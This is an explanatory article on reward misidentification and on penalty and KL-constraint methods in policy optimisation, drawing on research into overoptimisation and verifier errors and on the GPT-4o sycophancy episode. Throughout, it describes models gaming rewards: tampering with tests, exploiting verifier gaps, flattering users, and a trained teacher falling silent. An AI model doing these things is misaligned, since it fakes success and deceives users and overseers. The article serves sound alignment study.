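# Penalties and conservative constraints in policy optimisation when the reward is wrong

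## What reward misidentification is and why training makes it worse

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. A reward function turns the result of the system's actions into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have long used this method for game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it for the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. If the reward function differs from what the designers want, training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that nobody intended. To reduce the damage from a faulty reward, designers can subtract a penalty from it or limit how far training may change the system.

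### Policies, rewards and preferences

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For each situation, or state, it assigns a probability to every available action. For a robot arm, the state is the position and speed of the joints, and the action is a set of motor torques. For a language model, the state is the user's prompt, and a whole answer can be treated as a single action. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Policy optimisation searches for a policy with a high expected return. The policy is usually a neural network. The algorithm runs the policy, compares the returns, shifts probability towards the actions that led to higher returns, and repeats this many thousands of times.

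The true reward measures what the designers want. For a task like "give a helpful answer", nobody can write this reward down or observe it during training. Designers instead train on a proxy reward, written by hand or fitted to data.

A common way to fit one is to ask people for comparisons. A person looks at two trajectories, or at two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. This is cheap: *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method, put the cost of 5,000 labels at roughly five hours of human labour. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

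P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two trajectories. If they are equal, each trajectory has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the trajectory with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the data can at best show how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*.

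A preference label also doesn't record why the annotator chose as they did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pick a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large one. A reward model that scores redness fits all of these comparisons, but it would wrongly score a small red box above a large blue one.

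### Reward misidentification and its neighbours

The red box is a case of reward misidentification, in which the proxy reward fits the available evidence but rewards the wrong feature. The term in this setting comes from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which defines it by two conditions. The learned reward must have low error on comparisons held out from training, and reinforcement learning on it must produce a policy that does poorly under the true reward. Because the error is low, a developer can't catch the problem by checking accuracy on held-out data, as they would with a poorly fitted reward.

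Several related failures look much the same from outside. If an engineer writes a reward formula badly, another engineer can in principle read it and find the missing term, but a learned reward has no such formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward misspecification" for any proxy that fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of outcomes. Under that definition, misidentification is a special case in which the error enters through the data.

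Reward tampering is interference with the system that produces the score. Wang and colleagues give rewriting test suites as an example. The reward function may score its inputs sensibly, but the policy has falsified those inputs.

In goal misgeneralisation, the policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct throughout training, so a better reward would not help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, cite the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always to the right in training. A policy can earn full reward by running right, and it may keep running right when the coin is somewhere else.

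In reward hacking, a policy gains proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. The term applies whatever caused the error in the proxy, and misidentification is one possible cause.

### What Tien and colleagues found

Studying the failure properly requires knowing the true reward, so Tien and colleagues used simulated tasks in which it was a known formula. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers mixed random actions into an expert policy at six levels, from none to all, to produce trajectories ranging from excellent to useless. They used the true reward to label the preferred trajectory in each pair, with up to 52,326 pairs per task, but did not use it again in training. A small neural network learned a reward from the labels,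 and a standard algorithm optimised a policy on that reward for a million steps.

In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the policy optimised on the learned reward and the second is for a policy optimised on the true reward. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
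| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The column of learned returns matters most. In all three tasks, the bad policy had a higher learned return than the competent one. If the only problem had been that the optimiser failed to find good behaviour, the competent policy would have had the higher learned return, so the optimiser worked and the reward was wrong.

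The Reacher arm folded up and spun at great speed. In the preference data, high joint speed was very weakly correlated with high reward, and the reward model had given speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the arm spun so much faster than anything in the data that the speed term outweighed the rest of the score. In Feeding, nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth falls along with the real distance. The reward model had learned the signed distance, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head.

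More data helped, though unevenly. As the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, while success in Itch Scratching never got above about 1%. Misidentification was mostly absent in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the largest dataset, the learned reward for that task ranked the good policy well above the bad one. Misidentification is therefore not inevitable, and it seems to be a risk mainly where the true reward combines many features or where the model can learn to rely on many irrelevant ones.

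Distractors are inputs that have no bearing on the true reward, such as the joint speeds in Reacher. When the researchers removed them, the Reacher policy improved drastically, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors that remained. Removing distractors brought no such gain in Feeding, where the problem was that the model had learned the wrong relationship between a relevant input and the reward.

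Noise in the preference labels sharply reduced the policy's performance without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. The noise came from a simulated rater that chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, instead of always picking the better trajectory, and mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Across these runs, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

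Hiding relevant information from the reward model did even more harm. When the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information impaired reward learning, not the robot's ability to do the task.

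### How optimisation leaves the data behind

A reward model is, at best, accurate on behaviour like that in its training data. Elsewhere it extrapolates, and it will score some behaviour too highly. Policy optimisation searches for high scores, so it finds this overrated behaviour and moves the policy towards it. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but stronger optimisation leads the policy to outputs that were rare in the evaluator's data and whose scores depend mainly on surface features.

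Tien and colleagues measured the drift by training a classifier to distinguish the optimised policy's behaviour from the behaviour in the preference data. They used the classifier to estimate the KL divergence, an average log-ratio between two probability distributions. In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward model observed everything, and it rose to 13.2 with noisy preferences and 45.7 when the food was hidden. But noise slightly lowered the drift in one Reacher setting, and removing distractors raised it in Feeding, so distance from the data is a fairly rough warning sign.

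They also computed a standard distance between each learned reward and the true one, where smaller is better. On the preference data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states the policy visited, it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130), so a developer who looked only at the preference data would have chosen the wrong reward model.

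The same researchers also tried collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour in each of 50 rounds, but the policy remained poor while test error remained low. They call this attempt preliminary, and it does not show that fresh data cannot work. All of this evidence comes from small networks, simulated robots and artificial raters, so later work has to establish how far it applies to large language models.

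### What later work has added

The closest parallel for language models is an experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. They took a public dataset of model answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the "true" reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They then varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training pairs, and tested the reward model on answers where the correlation was reversed. With no correlation in training, accuracy was 69.3% on familiar data and 64.5% on the reversed data. With a correlation of 0.9, it was 67.6% and 57.8%. Accuracy therefore fell by only 1.7 points on familiar data, which is what a developer would normally check, but by 6.7 points on the reversed data. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the two scores are correlated even without deliberate selection. Kobalczyk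 and van der Schaar attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of informative examples, which unlimited data would fix. They did not train a policy on these rewards, so the experiment does not show how far optimisation would have exploited the error.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that splits the learned reward into a part that tracks real acceptability and a spurious part. It constructs a two-point case in which optimisation lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. In practice, spurious features include response length and sycophancy, according to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025).

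Hwang and colleagues tried to get more out of each comparison. They built a version of the box problem with cubes, in which the larger cube always had the same colour during training. In the picking task, reward accuracy fell from 98% to 54% when they swapped the colours. When the reward model worked from camera images, accuracy fell to 17%, so it favoured the wrong cube in about five pairs out of six. Their remedy attaches a short reason to each preference ("the cube is larger") and trains the model to account for the choice by that reason alone. With a second task in the training mix, accuracy after the swap was 82%, compared with 60% for the same mix without reasons. The reasons were synthetic and always right, whereas real annotators will sometimes give wrong ones.

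Chen and colleagues instead ask about the trajectories that would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. In one of their grid-world tasks, the policy's average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7, mostly because the learned reward depended on the wrong feature in fewer runs. They ran each method five times and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

### Two cases from deployed models

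OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT‑4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

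As with the simulated robots, the measured results looked good: offline evaluations were positive, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Two days after the rollout, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) to soften the behaviour, and the next day it began a full return to the previous version. It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no experiment that separates their effects.

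The cause is better documented in a less serious case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins and gremlins in metaphors to an optional "Nerdy" personality. After the launch of GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage its playful style also favoured creature words, which nobody had asked for but which had accompanied that style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to answers to the same problem without them.

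The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Training applied the reward only under that personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality. OpenAI attributes this partly to a loop in which answers from one round of training became example answers for a later round. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT‑5.5 had already started training by then, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

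In both cases, people noticed the behaviour and then corrected it by removing the model, signal or data responsible. That is the right repair once someone knows which feature is rewarded incorrectly. Limiting the damage with a penalty during training is harder, because it has to be done before anyone knows.

### Proxy reward minus penalty

Most such methods share one form. Training maximises

expected proxy reward − λ × penalty

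where λ, the penalty strength, sets how many points of proxy reward the policy must gain to make up for one unit of penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary optimisation. At a very large λ the proxy hardly counts, and the policy learns little from it. A close relative sets a limit on the penalty and maximises the proxy reward within it.

The methods differ in what they penalise. One family penalises departure from known behaviour, usually measured as the KL divergence from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The strength of this penalty is conventionally written β. Pessimistic methods penalise actions whose reward estimates are uncertain. A third approach penalises side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not require. The last penalises misbehaviour detected by a monitor, which is a classifier or a language model.

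Penalising drift does not always help. Tien and colleagues used their classifier's estimate of drift as the penalty, at strengths from 0.01 to 10, and the policies got worse. Their explanation is that the classifier, which stayed fixed during training, gave the optimiser one more learned quantity to exploit. They still expected that other versions of the penalty could succeed.

A small example with invented probabilities and rewards lets us compare the methods numerically. A coding model gets a programming task and can give one of three answers: an unfinished program, a correct one, or one that tampers with the tests so that they report success.

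| Answer | Base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished program | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct program | 39% | 1 | 1 |
| Tampers with the tests | 1% | −2 | 2 |

The expected true reward of the base policy is 0.60 × 0 + 0.39 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.37, and its expected proxy reward is 0.41. The proxy looks excellent on this policy's own answers. Among random pairs of answers of different kinds, it ranks 96% correctly, and its only errors are on pairs that include tampering, which is rare.

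The simplest way to optimise is to draw several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. With six draws, the expected true reward rises to 0.78, because the kept answer is rarely an unfinished program and involves tampering only 6% of the time. With a hundred draws, at least one tampering answer turns up 63% of the time, and the expected true reward falls to −0.90. The expected proxy reward keeps rising, from 0.41 with one draw to 1.01 with six and 1.63 with a hundred. Full optimisation puts all the probability on tampering, which gives a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −2.

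The best policy always writes the correct program and earns a true reward of 1. Under the proxy, tampering scores one point higher than the correct program. A per-answer penalty therefore restores the right optimum once the penalty for tampering exceeds the penalty for the correct program by more than one point.

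## Keeping the policy close to known behaviour

The most common penalty increases as the policy moves away from the base policy. Developers have a fair idea of how the base policy behaves, and the answers in the reward model's training data often come from it or a similar policy. A policy that stays close to the base policy should therefore produce answers that the proxy reward scores reliably.

### The penalty, token by token

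For a single prompt, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of a policy π from a base policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. The log ratio is positive for answers that the policy gives more often than the base policy does, and negative for answers it gives less often. The total is never below zero, and it equals zero only if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the three-answer example, the base policy tampers with the tests 1% of the time, so a policy that always tampers has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats.

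A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log ratio for the whole answer is therefore the sum of the log ratios for the tokens. During training, the software runs the base model on the same text as the policy and subtracts

β × [log π(token | text so far) − log π₀(token | text so far)]

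from the reward at every token. The reward model's score is added once, at the end. Suppose the policy gave the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the base model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Only the second token costs anything. Its log ratio is log 3 = 1.10, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.11 points. For an answer that the base model likes better than the policy does, the penalty is negative. Averaged over the policy's own answers, it comes to β times the KL divergence.

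KL divergence rises more when probability moves to behaviour that was rare before. In the three-answer example, moving ten percentage points from unfinished programs to correct ones gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, while moving the same ten points to tampering gives 0.17. The divergence is infinite if the new policy puts any probability on an answer that the base policy never gives. Total variation distance adds up the absolute changes in probability, regardless of how rare the behaviour was. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise the proxy reward gain any probability, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

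### The best policy under the penalty

Training with the penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r(a) is the proxy reward. The best policy has a simple formula:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = β log[π*(a)/π₀(a)] + β log Z. Putting this back into the objective leaves

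J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π*. For tasks with many steps, the optimum has the same form at each step, as Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. The reward in the exponent is replaced by the expected total reward from that step on, minus the penalties at later steps.

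Applied to the three-answer example, the formula gives these results:

| β | Correct program | Tampering | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 51% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 61% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 65% | 6% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
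| 0.25 | 41% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.74 | 2.31 |

As β falls, the true reward rises to a peak of about 0.54 near β = 0.8 and then falls sharply. The proxy reward keeps rising, so it does not indicate when the true reward has peaked.

Tampering becomes more likely relative to the correct program at every β. Its proxy reward is one point higher, so the formula multiplies the odds of tampering relative to the correct program by exp(1/β). Those odds start at 1 to 39, so tampering becomes the more common answer once β drops below about 0.27. A fixed penalty on tampering could remove this incentive, but the KL penalty can't, because it depends on the policy's own probabilities. At the optimum, the KL penalty is exactly one point higher for tampering than for the correct program, which cancels the extra reward.

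Keeping the best of six draws reaches a true reward of 0.78, well above any in the table, at a KL divergence of 0.73 nats. Drawing six times can make tampering at most six times as common, whereas the exponential weighting in the KL-penalised optimum makes it nearly 14 times as common at β = 0.5. That optimum has the highest *proxy* reward available at its distance from the base policy, and in this example achieving that reward involves a good deal of tampering.

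### Overoptimisation in GPT-3 models

The same rise and fall appears in trained language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, made at OpenAI with GPT‑3-generation models. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They did this with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

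The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The first curve falls back to zero gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the second at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the result at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

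Larger reward models had a smaller b. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of these runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base. A penalised policy ended up closer to the base, but its gold score was no higher than that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits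 how far each update moves from the previous policy, so even their unpenalised runs were partly constrained.

Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, though it takes more training steps. Gao and colleagues looked for this reduction but couldn't measure one.

A distance that is safe for one method cannot serve as a limit for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach similar scores. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence.

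Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these algorithms, with GPT‑4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

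It is less clear how much data a given distance requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, and that later work mostly takes the proxy as given. A developer can't read from the 2022 curves how many nats a particular preference dataset can support.

The gold model is itself a reward model, built on the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues note that the errors of different reward models may be correlated. The experiment also can't capture any gap between what human raters choose and what they want.

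### Who still uses the penalty

Published recipes for training language models no longer all include a KL penalty towards a base model, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge models were trained with one. Much recent training takes its reward from an automatic verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. The objective published for DeepSeek‑R1, an influential reasoning model from early 2025, kept the KL term. DAPO, an open recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released that March, dropped it. The researchers argued that learning to reason at length takes a model far from its starting point, so there is little reason for keeping it close.

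*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a paper from the same month, also dropped the penalty, but for a different reason. Its reward came from a rule-based check, which applies the same rule however far the policy has moved, while a learned reward model is reliable only near its training data. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing time that the base model would use.

Theoretical work hasn't followed this shift. Hong and colleagues still treat KL-penalised training as the standard form in 2026. Lambert reports that researchers also use the KL divergence as a diagnostic, watching it closely during training because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. The leading laboratories publish too little about their training to show how common each choice is among the strongest models.

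### Why staying close should help

The case for the penalty assumes that the proxy reward is accurate on the sort of answers the base policy gives, that the base policy behaves acceptably, and that a policy with a small KL divergence from it keeps giving the same sort of answers. If all three hold, a gain in proxy reward should be a real gain, and a bad outcome that was very unlikely before training should remain unlikely.

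Each claim is plausible, but any one can be false while the others are true. Each failure also needs a different fix, since a tighter limit on KL divergence does not help if the base policy already misbehaves.

### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A small KL divergence keeps the policy's typical behaviour close to the base policy's, but the average reward can still be far from the base policy's because an average can depend on very rare events. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this matters by writing the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and asking how fast the probability of very high values shrinks.

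A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(-ct) for every positive c. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the extreme scores come from error in the proxy and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of these policies ends up no higher than the base policy's.

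Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. It then exceeds 1,000 once in a million answers. A policy that raises this chance to 1%, and leaves everything else in proportion, has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Rewards above 1,000 average 2,000 in this distribution, so the average reward goes up by about 20. A policy that instead raises the chance of exceeding a million from one in a trillion to 0.001% also increases the average by about 20, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats, so the same gain takes less divergence when it comes from rarer, higher rewards.

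If the chance of exceeding t is exp(−t) instead, aiming for higher rewards no longer reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain in average reward. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 to the average and requires about 10 nats, and so does raising the chance of exceeding a million to 0.001%. In general, when tails are light, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

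These results concern which policies exist, and training may not find them. When a developer subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward and maximises the result, Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL divergence, or a β that the software keeps adjusting to hit a target divergence. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme the exploit is. Making the exploit more extreme raises the reward without increasing the KL divergence, and the policy can then let the quality of its ordinary answers fall.

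Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophe but doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. In the three-answer example, the proxy never exceeds 2, and the true reward still falls to −0.74. Clipping also means that a trading system isn't rewarded or penalised for the full size of huge gains or losses. Another option is to penalise rare behaviour more heavily with chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) itself, not its logarithm, over the policy's answers and then subtracts 1. It is about 100 in both of the 1/t² cases above, so aiming for rarer, higher rewards no longer makes the same gain cheaper. Applying the KL penalty to the occupancy measure (the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits) instead of to actions doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem.

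Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion, have light or heavy tails. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

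Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the researchers also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

This is only partly reassuring, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, the two models are small by current standards, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly prove that its error is light-tailed.

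Light tails aren't enough on their own, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero, but their theorem requires light tails, an unbounded true reward, and an error that is *independent* of the true reward. They say that real reward models seem to violate independence. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. The highest proxy scores then belong overwhelmingly to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting harder on the proxy never gets past the middling range.

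The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably fell because the answers with large errors were also worse answers. If the error had been independent of the gold score and light-tailed, more optimisation should have kept improving the gold score, only more slowly than the proxy. The errors in OpenAI's reward models may instead have been heavy-tailed, which nobody outside the company could check. Either way, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

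### Errors among ordinary answers

Even if the penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy, it helps only if the proxy is accurate there. High test accuracy is weak evidence of that, as Tien and colleagues showed with simulated robots.

Part of the argument for dropping the KL term is that automatic verifiers are supposed to be better than learned reward models, but verifiers also make errors. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Correct answers and hacks both earn a reward of 1, so the objective depends only on their combined probability.

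The balance between correct answers and hacks can shift during training. All the model's answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that raises the probability of correct answers relative to rejected ones may raise the probability of hacks even faster. Hacks that are already common also contribute more to each update, which can make them more common.

In their experiment with a language model, the task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen2‑0.5B, on a mix of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

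For such a case, Moya and colleagues derive a limit on the KL divergence under a KL penalty, assuming idealised training that follows the exact gradient. If training starts at the base policy, the penalised objective never falls below its starting value, and the acceptance rate can't exceed 1. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the acceptance rate at the start. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack can then change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

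At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the probability of a hack can change by at most 10 percentage points. But a policy that starts with an acceptance rate of 50% and trains at β = 0.1 has a limit on KL divergence of 5 nats. At that limit, the square root in the inequality exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer restricts how much the probability can change.

The penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not the direction of the change. All of the change it permits can go toward replacing correct answers with reward hacks.

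The formula for the optimum shows that much then depends on the base policy. If we change the three-answer example so that tampering and the correct program both have a proxy reward of 1, the exponential multiplies both their probabilities by the same factor, so the penalised optimum keeps the base policy's ratio between them. At β = 0.5 the correct program rises from 39% to 81% and tampering from 1% to 2.1%, which is a good result. If the base policy had tampered as often as it solved the task, tampering would make up half of all accepted answers at every β.

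Moya and colleagues turn this into a general impossibility result. For any division of the accepted answers into correct ones and hacks, swapping the labels leaves the verifier's rewards unchanged, so training produces exactly the same record. But an update that reduces hacks under the original labels reduces correct answers under the swapped ones. No method that uses only this record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers under both labellings. This limit applies to the KL penalty, which is computed from the policy and the base policy alone.

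Developers usually know more than this worst-case result assumes. If they have good reason to believe that the base policy seldom cheats, they can rule out the swapped labelling, and a small KL divergence then keeps cheating rare. Alternatively, they can collect new information. In the digit task, a correction based on checking accepted answers against the truth brought correctness to 97.2% when the researchers checked all of them, and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

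### A base policy that only imitates

The remaining reason to use the penalty is that people trust the base policy. For a language model, that policy is normally a predictor of human text, perhaps with further training on good examples. People may trust the humans who wrote the examples, but the penalty measures distance from a model of those humans. Cohen and colleagues argue that the model can behave very differently from the humans themselves.

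Their simplest point is that a policy can have a small KL divergence from a model that imitates people well, yet a large divergence from the people themselves. Suppose the programmers whose work trained the coding model never tamper with tests, but the model does so 1% of the time because its training data can't rule tampering out. The KL divergence of the programmers from the model, the usual measure of imitation, is only 0.01 nats, which is an excellent fit. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the programmers, because it sometimes does what they never do.

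They then show that a careful imitator *should* leave such openings. Their theoretical imitator is a Bayesian predictor that considers every computable model of the demonstrators and gives simpler models more weight. For any model of how the demonstrators act, and any event that has never happened before, there is a second model that agrees with the first until the event and then pursues maximum reward. The second model needs only a slightly longer program, which also describes the event and the reward. Data from before the event can't separate the two models, because they predict the same behaviour until then, so the imitator has to keep giving the second some weight.

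A policy can exploit that belief by waiting for the event and then switching. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the imitator's weight on the switch is about one in a million, and switching adds about 14 nats to the KL divergence. This increase occurs only once, however long the policy acts afterwards.

More training data hardly helps, because it makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet only slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions even after enormous amounts of driving data have been collected.

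No real system is an ideal Bayesian predictor, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in the base version of Mixtral‑8x7B, an open language model. They used it to simulate a student and as the base policy for a teacher. They then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning in 256-token conversations, where the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by a small sentiment classifier. They first tried an ordinary penalty per token, but a weak penalty stopped mattering once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one prevented it from learning at all. They switched to a hard cap of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

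With 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and silence from the teacher tends to produce silence from the student. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the base model also gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less completely. GPT‑3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained base model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

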